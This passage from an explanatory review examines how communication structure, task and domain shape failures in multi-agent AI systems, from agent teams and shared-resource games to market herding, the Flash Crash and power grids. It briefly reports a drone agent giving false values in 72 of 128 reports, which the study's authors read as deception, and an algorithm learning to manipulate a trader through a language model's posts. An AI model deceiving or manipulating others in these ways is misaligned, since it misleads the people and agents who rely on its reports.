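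Even a small bias toward believing a claim can matter more than which agents are linked. Suppose each round of exchanges raises the group's average belief in the claim by b. If the average starts at m(0), it is m(0) + Tb after T rounds, until it reaches the maximum of 1. With b = 0.01 and a starting average of 0.3, the group becomes certain after 70 rounds. For a given b, this result is the same for any network, whether or not the claim is true.

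Dhayalkar then used the measured reactions to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. A standard measure of network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in final beliefs. Populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims regardless of the network.

These results are compatible with the message-fault experiment, in which one extra link had a large effect. In that experiment, evidence often had only one chance to arrive, so a missing path could determine the outcome. In Dhayalkar's populations, agents keep exchanging opinions, so a claim has many chances to reach everyone and the model's own bias has time to build up. However, all eight models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may have less bias or a different one.

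### Does knowing the pattern help to find the fault?

If different patterns tend to fail in different ways, a diagram of the team might help someone investigate a failure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), using records of 851 runs. An AI judge read each record and marked which of 14 types of failure it contained, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to check the result.

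The judge could score from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed failures and false alarms. When a small model acting as the judge also received information about the communication pattern, its score rose from 0.173 to 0.350. A stronger model gained much less, from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because it could already work out more of the pattern from the messages.

The judge identified the type of failure but not the agent or step that caused it. An investigator who knows that a layered team often loses information can focus on the handoffs, but still has to find which one failed.

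It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the links. The 851 records came from three software frameworks, each with only one pattern, so information about the pattern was also information about the framework. The judge also received typical failure rates for each pattern, which Liu and colleagues had calculated from earlier records. It could have improved simply by learning which mistakes are common in each framework.

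To separate the effects of communication pattern and framework, Liu and colleagues ran four patterns in the same software. Their system identified the correct pattern from the logs in 76.5% of 408 runs, compared with 25% by chance, which shows that the links between agents leave recognisable traces in the messages. But the improvement in diagnosis comes from other sets of records.

### From a failed task to wider damage

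The experiments on working teams used only a handful of agents and stopped when the team produced a result. They measured lost identifiers, false statements and failed tasks, but not the effects on anyone who relied on the result. They are therefore relevant only to the first part of the Fraunhofer claim, about how the interaction structure affects the agents' joint behaviour. Dhayalkar's populations are far larger but also contain only agents and their opinions.

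The teams also did not act in a market or power grid that reacted to their decisions and influenced the next ones. A communication pattern that protects one team from a lost message might therefore not help when thousands of teams push a price in the same direction.

A team of agents that fails more often can be less dangerous than one that fails less often. An operator can rerun a task that stopped because evidence was missing, but if a team produces a deployment file without the required security restriction, someone may put it into use.

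## How does the task change the effect of an interaction structure?

The experiments on faulty messages varied the links between agents and tried to keep the task the same. When the task varies instead and the team's structure stays the same, that structure can raise the team's success rate by more than half on one task and cut it by more than two thirds on another.

### Five structures, six sets of tasks

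Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides the work among three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents discuss their answers with one another for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also talk among themselves.

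Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on four sets of tasks, and eight of the nine worked on two more. Each model used five structures on each set, for a total of 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same prompts and tools and a matched budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. A team therefore had no more tokens than an agent working alone, and every message between its members used some of them.

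The table shows how two of the teams did compared with a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

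The centralised team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while the independent team lowered the rate in Minecraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the relative change from working together was only −0.3%, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Kim and colleagues describe the ranking of the structures as stable across tasks, but command-line work reversed the usual order of the centralised and independent teams.

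### Why splitting the work helps one task and harms another

The agents' logs may explain the two extremes. An agent researching a merger alone searched the news, then the company's filings, and covered neither very well. In the centralised team, one agent researched the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the coordinator combined their findings.

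In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team given the same task assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and everyone could already see the inventory, so giving those two jobs to separate agents saved no time. Each step also depended on the one before, so little could be done in parallel. The team used its budget on messages, although the task required little communication.

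Complexity alone doesn't explain the contrast. Kim and colleagues rated the complexity of financial analysis at 0.407 and of the Minecraft tasks at 0.419, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they based these ratings partly on how badly teams did, so the ratings aren't an independent test. They also inferred how easily each task divides from the logs, rather than measuring it beforehand.

Another possible explanation is that teams have less to add when a single agent already does well. In the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

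0.040 − 0.236z

where z is how far the single agent's success rate lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%, and is negative above that. Financial analysis falls below this threshold and Minecraft above it. However, single agents did even better at office work, where the centralised team lost only 1.2%, so a high starting point can't account for most of the loss in Minecraft.

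The threshold is also less certain than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call it their most robust finding because the coefficient for single-agent success remained significant after they adjusted for having only six sets of tasks. But that coefficient shows only that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for a team. The coefficient for the shrinking benefit of extra agents, −0.236, did not remain significant after the same adjustment.

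### What the error factors measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These factors can't refer to the number of failed tasks, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, and even doubling that rate would exceed 100%.

The figures are "trace-level" factors. A trace is the log of what the agents wrote and did. The factor estimates, from the tokens in the log, how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. The task-level error ratio is a simpler measure:

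error ratio = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

For independent teams, the average rates give 63.0% ÷ 53.4%, or 1.18.

| Structure | Average success rate | Error ratio from these averages | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |

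Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Decentralised teams had a higher trace-level factor than centralised ones but succeeded slightly more often. The factor also had no significant effect of its own on success in the fitted equation.

Independent agents score worst because no other agent checks their work. A coordinator can compare one agent's figures with another's and send a mistake back. Agents in a discussion can challenge each other, but the aggregator in an independent team passes on whatever it receives. For example, independent teams lost track of earlier information at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams.

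"Amplification" is a misleading word for this, because independent agents never react to one another and so no feedback loop can enlarge an error. The highest factor in the study comes from the structure with the least interaction, so it is not evidence of unstable emergence. It also does not show how the task affects the spread of errors, because Kim and colleagues calculated one factor for each structure and used it for all six sets of tasks.

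### Picking the best structure without predicting the result

The fitted equation predicts a success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success and several measures of coordination. It explained only 37.3% of the variation among configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back, but it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of them, compared with 20% for a random choice among five.

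Both figures can be true because choosing a structure only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose the equation predicts 60% for a centralised team and 50% for a single agent, and the real rates are 40% and 30%. Both predictions are 20 points too high, but the centralised team is still the right choice.

The 87% applies to new configurations of familiar tasks. When Kim and colleagues fitted the equation without a whole set of tasks, it predicted success rates on those tasks poorly. It also failed to identify the best structure for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best, with a success rate of 56%. Their actual success rates were 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did better with each model.

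A simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360. Adding the detailed measures of coordination, the single-agent success rate and all the interactions between them raised this by only 0.013. The communication pattern therefore contributed little beyond the three basic variables to predicting whether a team would succeed, but it mattered much more for choosing between teams on a known task.

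### Agents that compete

All of these teams worked towards a common result. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; also published as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*) included agents whose interests partly conflicted. Most conditions had three to ten runs, on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

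In one test, five agents shared a server with a capacity of 20 units. Each could request between 2 and 8. If the total request R exceeded 20, every agent received

request × (20/R)²

If all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8. If everyone asks for 8, each gets only 2 and half the server's capacity is wasted. This overload is stable because an agent that cuts its request to 4 while the others still ask for 8 gets only 1.2, so no agent gains by cutting its request alone.

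Huang and colleagues told the agents to put their own work first, to put the limit first, or to pursue both without a stated priority. The server wasted less capacity under the second and third instructions, but none of the instructions eliminated the overload. The agents harmed one another through the server without needing to exchange messages.

In another test, adding a fee changed how the same three agents shared the same queue. Each agent needed ten hours on a processor, but only twenty cheap hours were available. An agent that had just finished a stage of its work could move a rival to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other, use up the cheap hours and leave the second unable to finish. When it cost $80, their alliance ended early, the second agent got its turn and fewer runs ended in a monopoly.

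Rewards alone could also make a team fail. Three agents had to divide a project's three required steps among themselves. When two of the steps carried very low rewards, all three runs failed because the agents kept waiting for one another to take those two. Price-setting agents behaved less consistently. Depending on the prompt, prices stayed high or kept rising in none, one or three of five runs.

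### Agents that hand work on

In a sequence, a later agent may see only what the previous one wrote. Huang and colleagues had three agents turn a technical report into an advertisement. The first read the report, the second wrote a draft from the first agent's interpretation, and the third polished that draft. An AI judge scored the loss of meaning from 1 to 10, and the averages for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Omissions and exaggerations made up 56 of the 61 distortions the judge identified. For instance, a product that was waterproof only in a pool might become "beach-ready".

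The same sequence of agents can be safe or dangerous depending on how the agents regard one another. In a test on a medical task, the second of five agents recommended the correct treatment and the third, a biased senior clinician, recommended a wrong one. The last two agents rejected the wrong plan in all ten runs when their prompts did not present the clinician as an authority. They accepted it in all ten runs when the prompts emphasised the clinician's experience, even though those prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong.

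Private interests can distort a handoff too. In a search exercise, one drone agent had the only map and told a second which locations were valuable. The agent with the map had the team's score as its first goal and its own score as its second. It gave false values in 72 of 128 reports. Huang and colleagues interpret this as deception, but they did not test the agent when it had nothing to gain, so some of the false values may have been mistakes.

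### Agents that decide together

Huang and colleagues tested a collective decision by giving ten agents a false news story. Seven quickly found popular sources that supported it, and three checked specialist sources that contradicted it. Another agent read all the arguments and gave a verdict. After five rounds, its verdict was wrong in six of ten runs, although nobody had told it to follow the majority.

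This group had independent verifiers with the right answer, which agents in a handoff often lack, but the verdict was still wrong. A link from a reliable source helps little if the agent receiving the evidence gives more weight to popularity.

Mediation helped when the disagreement was over values instead of facts. Three agents with different cultural rules tried to plan a festival. When a fourth agent only summarised their positions, one of three runs reached the required level of agreement, and not consistently. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs reached it. This may overstate the mediator's effect, because the same agent scored how close the group was to agreeing.

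### A shared resource that can collapse

In GovSim, the shared-resource test that Darius and colleagues cite, these problems play out over a longer period. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) placed five agents around a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately chose how much to catch, saw what everyone had taken and talked about it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. A run counted as survival if the fish lasted 12 months.

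If h is the stock and H is the total catch, the stock follows the rule

h(t+1) = 2 × (h(t) − H)

as long as the result is below 100. A catch of 50 keeps a full lake full. But if the stock is ever 2 tons short and the agents go on taking 50, the shortfall grows to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tons, and the next catch empties the lake. In the notation of the earlier price example, g is 2. This positive feedback comes from the way fish reproduce, and it exists whatever the links between the agents. To keep the lake stable, the agents have to oppose it by catching less when the stock falls.

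Most of the 15 models did not survive in any run. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. Adding a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents lowered the survival rate to 33.3%.

Changing only the story also changed the results. When Piatti and colleagues replaced the fishery with a sheep pasture or a river polluted by factories, but kept the mathematics the same, the agents did worse. One possible reason is that agents had to think about two things in these versions, such as sheep and grass, instead of only fish.

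Survival improved when the prompt told agents what would happen if everyone took too much. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also examines this approach. Other successors vary conditions that the original study kept equal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) lets one agent seize what is left in the pool, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes groups linked as chains, stars and trees.

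In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents fishing in a lake could propose and vote on rules, which the software then carried out. When fish were plentiful, this raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five. A way of organising agents that works in good times may therefore offer a larger system no protection in a crisis.

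### Too little contact

Agents can also fail because they take too little notice of one another. Darius and colleagues cite grid-world experiments as an example of inadequate communication. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) planned or trained the behavior of two agents separately, then put them in the same small grid world.

In the first of two experiments, the agents had to collect coins. When one agent was equally far from two coins, it sometimes chose the one its partner would reach first. It then kept arriving too late, trailing behind its partner without collecting anything. This happened in 15 of 20 random layouts. A correction that sent the agents in different directions reduced the average time to collect all the coins by at least four steps.

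In the second experiment, two agents reached a doorway from opposite sides at the same moment and blocked each other until the run ended after 30 steps. When one of the trained agents first made a short detour, both reached their targets in an average of 13 steps.

Each agent had taken the shortest route. The doorway stays blocked, but no feedback makes the blockage worse. Altmann and colleagues solved both problems without messages, by changing the penalty for taking certain routes or by changing the target an agent aimed for. The agents needed a way to avoid conflicting plans, and conversation is only one option.

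### How much contact helps a search?

Older studies of group problem-solving differ on how much contact is best. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated problem solvers who copied their more successful neighbours. On complex problems, well-connected networks did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone adopted the same fairly good solution before anyone found a better one. Solutions stayed more varied in networks where information spread slowly.

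*Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) tested whether groups of people solve problems better when information spreads slowly between them. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 tried to solve a complex problem and could see their neighbours' results. The well-connected groups did better, even though the problem had features that should have favoured slower networks.

Mason and Watts attribute the difference to how people choose between copying and exploring. Lazer and Friedman's simulated solvers followed a fixed rule, while people's choices depended on the network and on what they stood to gain. The best network for a search may therefore depend on both the problem and how readily the network's members copy one another. For language-model agents, this readiness to copy could change with the model or the prompt.

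### Which features of the task matter?

Kim and colleagues' task sets differ in many ways at once, but some of the smaller tests changed only one feature, such as the fee for moving a rival up the queue. Together, the studies suggest five things to examine before choosing a structure.

| Feature | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Decomposability | Agents can work in parallel if they don't need one another's results. Otherwise, messages may cost more than the division of labour saves. |
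| Sequence | Each handoff can lose a condition or add an error, so later agents may need access to the original source. |
| Shared resources | Agents affect one another even without messages. Someone may have to limit their total use. |
| Conflicting interests | A link can carry a false report or help some agents exclude others. Fees and rewards may matter as much as the links. |
| Checkable errors | A coordinator or a discussion can correct mistakes if there is evidence to check them against and the agents give it enough weight. |

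The last feature, how easily answers can be verified, affects how safely a team can use the others. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams that checked their work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numerical answers are easier to verify.

One job can also combine several of these features. Suppose a bank uses a team of agents to assess each loan. The agents can read different parts of an applicant's accounts in parallel, but the decision has to wait for their findings. If a hundred such teams lend from the same limited pool of money, they also share a resource, and a structure that works well within each team does not limit their total lending.

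## How do finance and electricity supply differ when many agents react alike?

Herding means that many agents make the same move because they copy one another or respond to the same signal. It can happen wherever agents watch a price, so comparing finance with electricity supply changes the domain while keeping the form of interaction roughly the same. In a financial market, buyers can disappear within minutes, but an exchange can halt trading until they return. On an electricity grid, devices that all switch on at once draw power that has to be generated immediately.

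### What a domain contributes

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a way to describe such differences in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are, and he compared systems on two dimensions:

- **Interaction** is linear if the parts affect one another in an expected and visible order, as on an assembly line. It is complex if they can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand.
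- **Coupling** is tight if steps have to follow at once and in a fixed order, and loose if people can delay a step, change the order or substitute something else.

Perrow expected the worst accidents where interactions are complex and coupling is tight, because operators need time to understand a fault and don't have it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so an unexpected conflict between two departments rarely causes immediate disruption. He considered power grids tightly coupled, but their interactions fairly linear. Software agents that trade electricity and control household devices would make a grid more complex without loosening its coupling.

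Perrow based his placements on judgement rather than measurement, and they do not give the probability of an accident. He also denied that the 2008 financial crisis was an accident of this kind, because he thought people in charge had knowingly taken the risks. His idea of coupling is still useful here because it covers the slack in the world around the agents as well as the links between them.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

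On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analyses that day's trades in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. It also quotes the report by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

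At 2:32 p.m., when the market was already unsettled, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the contracts at first. The arbitrageurs sold shares at the same time, which carried the selling pressure into the share market.

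The fast traders and other intermediaries make money by buying and reselling quickly, so they hold few contracts at a time. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while other longer-term investors bought about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was five times what the intermediaries were willing to hold.

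Shortly before the low point, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated. The regulators' report describes them passing contracts back and forth like a "hot potato". In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This trading could have made the fund's algorithm sell faster, because the algorithm followed volume. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands n times in the next minute. The algorithm would then sell another 0.09n contracts, so the loop would amplify itself if n were above about 11. This could happen without anyone panicking and without the algorithm reacting to the falling price.

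By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a new starting price. Prices then steadied and began to rise.

The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, as FOW reports, but the market was now rising. The largest seller therefore followed the same rule before and after the pause, but after the pause buyers had returned.

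The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because lower prices triggered customers' standing orders to sell, which lowered prices further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices had recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In June, the SEC approved a five-minute halt across all American markets for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

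Darius and colleagues mention the Flash Crash as an example of how a herding bubble can burst. The crash is better evidence about buffers than about herding, since it began with one very large order. Kirilenko and colleagues found that fast traders' buying and selling was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. On those days, this small group of accounts had handled about a third of the trading without a crash.

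### When links between banks help

Falling prices can also weaken banks, and a bank that cannot repay its debts passes losses to its lenders. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that dense links between banks make the system safer when shocks are small but more fragile when shocks are large.

In this example, each of ten banks owes other banks 180 in total, has lent them the same amount, and can lose 10 before it fails. One bank then suffers a loss and can't repay part of its debt. The table shows what happens to the others if all ten are linked equally, and if they form two separate groups of five.

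| Unpaid debt | All ten linked | Two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Nine banks lose 5 each and none fails | Four banks lose 11.25 each and all four fail |
| 120 | Nine banks lose 13.3 each and all nine fail | Four banks lose 30 each and all four fail |

The fully linked network can absorb an unpaid debt of up to 90, because nine banks can each lose 10 without failing. If the debt is larger, every bank fails, whereas dividing the banks into separate groups would save five of them. Which network is safer therefore depends on the size of the shock.

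Herding can weaken a network before any bank defaults. Suppose ten fully linked banks can each absorb a loss of 10. If one fails to pay a debt of 45, the other nine lose 5 each and survive. But suppose all ten had earlier bought the same asset on the same signal, and its price fell, costing each bank 8. Each could then absorb only 2 more, so the same unpaid debt would ruin the other nine, even though the links between the banks hadn't changed.

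This example treats banks as passive. Real banks may also sell assets or withdraw loans to protect themselves, which can lower prices and spread the losses further.

### Do language-model traders copy one another?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models follow the crowd more than people do. They repeated an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see the history of earlier trades. Herding meant ignoring the hint and following the trend.

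| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on private information | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that relied on other people's trades instead | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models ignored their hints, they tended to trade against the trend. Relying on the hints was sometimes a mistake, because other traders' decisions can contain useful information. With guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed others when that was profitable, but they were still reluctant to herd.

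Changing the colours had a larger effect. When green meant a value was probably high and red meant it was probably low, the results resembled those with neutral colours. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, the models made very few rational decisions. If many traders used models that respond this way, one confusing label could mislead them all at once, even if none had copied another. The four models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

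The experiment tested copying, and Hansen and Lee explicitly set aside the danger that many firms might use similar models. That danger exists even if agents don't copy each other. Suppose 100 agents each follow their own hint 97% of the time. If all 100 receive the same hint, about 97 will make the same trade, so agents' resistance to following the crowd gives no protection when they all have the same private information.

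Other evidence on copying is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, cites Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in the text they were given. It also describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents, in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced bubbles. The survey found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets.

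### Different models with the same mistakes

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined the danger that Hansen and Lee left aside. They divided each agent's trade into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they cancel out in a large group. If they have an average correlation of ρ and each has a variance of σ², the variance of their average across N agents is

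(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by N. In the tests, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ², the part that doesn't shrink, was 0.010. Going from one agent to ten would therefore cut the variance from 0.021 to about 0.011, but going from ten to a thousand would lower it only to 0.010.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading situations and compared every pair of models. The more capable the two models were, the more similar their remainders. Whether they came from the same developer made no clear difference, so a firm that buys models from several developers may get less variety than it expects. However, each model appeared in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs were not independent, and the pattern is probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

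*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reaches a related conclusion from theory. In its model, agents that use different AI models still rely on what other agents do. Preventing this would also require the agents to interact in independent environments.

Reacting alike can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which agents running on the same language model traded an asset alongside agents that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The larger the share of language-model agents, the more closely the price followed the true value.

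Then every agent received eight comments in each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language-model agents, the average pricing error was now five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The share of language-model agents' trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

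The agents and the market rules were the same in both cases, so the truth of the information they shared determined whether their similarity steadied the price. The false comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily they follow instructions. Each market used a single model, so the test can't show whether a mixture of models would have done better.

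The type of AI matters too. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated runs on a mutual fund by investors who could withdraw early. Q-learning algorithms, the trial-and-error learners in the earlier pricing experiments, withdrew too often when the fund might default. After a few bad losses they learned to withdraw, so they had little chance to discover that staying usually paid.

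Language models calculated expected returns and were largely unaffected by default risk. But when the best choice depended on what others would do, they formed different beliefs, and some withdrew while others stayed. Their behaviour became more alike when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund, although a supervisor trying to prevent herding might expect varied information to have the opposite effect.

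### What financial authorities say

Several authorities warn that AI could make traders act alike, but their concerns differ. Hansen and Lee cite a 2024 report in which the Financial Stability Board said that widespread AI use could make firms' models more similar and markets more correlated. Slides by Lee (2026) list market concentration as a concern of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The slides also cite the International Monetary Fund as saying that herding is among the most frequently named risks of generative AI in capital markets.

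In her May 2026 speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook listed more correlated trading among the possible dangers of AI-driven algorithms (Cook, 2026). She also cited Hansen and Lee's finding as a reason to hope for fewer bubbles. The two statements are compatible, because traders who copy less can still make the same mistake. Both describe what could happen and don't measure how similar current trading systems are.

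### An imagined bubble in electricity

In the imagined smart grid that Darius and colleagues use as a scenario, software agents trade electricity for suppliers and households. Herding produces a price bubble in four steps:

1. **Signal:** a favourable forecast for renewable energy produces a positive result in programs that measure the mood of the news.
2. **Automated buying:** several trading agents treat this as a recommendation to buy, and the price rises slightly.
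3. **Momentum:** other agents and human traders notice the rise and buy as well.
4. **Media echo:** trade publications report the rising price, which improves the mood of the news and starts another round.

The signal is an odd reason to buy, because plenty of wind or sun normally makes electricity cheaper. An agent that learned from share prices to buy on good news could still make this mistake, and many agents with the same training could make it together. The resulting bubble should end by delivery, when there is plenty of power to sell.

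Darius and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues that found herding in energy markets during large swings in the oil price and crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Oil can be stored until the price recovers, so a trader who has bought too much has more time than one who has bought electricity for the next hour. Darius and colleagues don't expect mature trading agents to follow a trend indefinitely, but they argue that a short period of imitation could cause damage.

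The mixed market mentioned earlier contains trend-followers, contrarians and manipulators. Contrarians buy when the price is below the asset's underlying value and sell when it is above. Manipulators make small purchases that look like the start of a trend, wait for the trend-followers to join in, and then sell to them at the higher price. Darius and colleagues expect this mixture to produce bubbles of different sizes that nobody can predict.

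A simple calculation shows how trend-followers and contrarians can produce repeated bubbles even without manipulation. Let x again be the price's deviation, here from its underlying value. Trend-followers add a times the last price change, and contrarians remove a share b of the deviation:

x(t+1) = x(t) + a·(x(t) − x(t−1)) − b·x(t)

Suppose the price has just jumped by 10 and b is 0.3. If a is 0.5, the deviation rises to 12, falls slightly below zero and fades away. If a is 1.2, the deviation climbs to about 24, then the price falls to about 42 below the underlying value, and the swings keep growing. Under this rule, the price can settle only if a is below 1. Adding contrarians cannot make up for trend-followers who react too strongly, because it only makes the price turn sooner.

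Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can learn to manipulate other traders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a trading algorithm that controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The algorithm learned to influence another trader whose trades followed the mood of the posts, and raised its profit by about 50%.

Darius and colleagues say that extreme prices would endanger the security of supply, but their scenario doesn't show how a bubble would cause a blackout. A contract to buy electricity consumes no power, and traders who resell it before delivery only move money among themselves. A price affects the grid only when it changes what power stations and appliances do.

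### When devices answer the same price

Suppose a supplier offers a cheap tariff from midnight to 6 a.m., and 100,000 electric cars each need three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If they all start at midnight, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station, and drops by the same amount at 3 a.m. The tariff has moved the evening peak to midnight and may have made it higher, because without it the drivers would have plugged in at different times.

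A random delay of up to ten minutes would prevent a sudden jump in demand, which would instead rise by about 70 megawatts a minute, but it would still reach 700 megawatts. Lowering that peak would require longer delays. If half the cars started at midnight and half at 3 a.m., the peak would be 350 megawatts.

In *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2011), Sarvapali Ramchurn and colleagues warned that if each agent found the cheapest time for its own household to use electricity, their schedules could end up nearly identical and create large new peaks in demand. In simulations based on the average consumption of 26 million British homes, the researchers instead let agents adapt how long they postponed using appliances. This cut peak household demand by up to 17% without a central controller assigning each home a time.

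Regulators already use the simpler remedy. Since 2022, rules in Great Britain have required new home charge points to add a random delay, by default up to ten minutes, when they start charging or change its rate. The delay works like the coin tosses in the earlier price example and must be independent for each device for the same reason.

Germany found a similar danger in its solar panels. A grid's frequency rises when it has too much power, and older rules required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was sensible negative feedback for a single installation. But by about 2011 there were so many that, on a sunny day, the grid could have lost far more power at once than the roughly 3 gigawatts continental Europe kept in fast reserve, turning the surplus into a shortage.

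In 2012 the German government ordered many owners to have their equipment adjusted so that different installations would switch off at different frequencies. The installations were dangerous together because they all followed the same rule at the same threshold, even though they had no language models, exchanged no messages and did not trade. Varying the threshold was enough to fix the problem.

### Why nobody can pause a grid

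Much of a grid's electricity comes from heavy generators that turn in step, at a rate that corresponds to 50 hertz in Europe. When customers draw more power than the generators receive from their turbines, the difference comes from the energy of the rotation, and the generators slow down. If nothing reacts, the frequency at first falls each second by about

f₀·d/(2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, d is the shortage as a share of the generators' capacity, and H is the number of seconds for which the rotation alone could supply their full output. With a frequency of 50 hertz, a shortage of 5% and an H of 5 seconds, the fall is 0.25 hertz per second. After four seconds, the frequency would be 49 hertz, the level at which automatic equipment in continental Europe begins to disconnect customers.

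If the frequency falls much further, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery. This worsens the shortage and can cause other stations to disconnect, so the feedback changes from negative to positive. A five-second trading pause helped to end the Flash Crash, but five seconds would be too long for a grid in which nothing else reacted.

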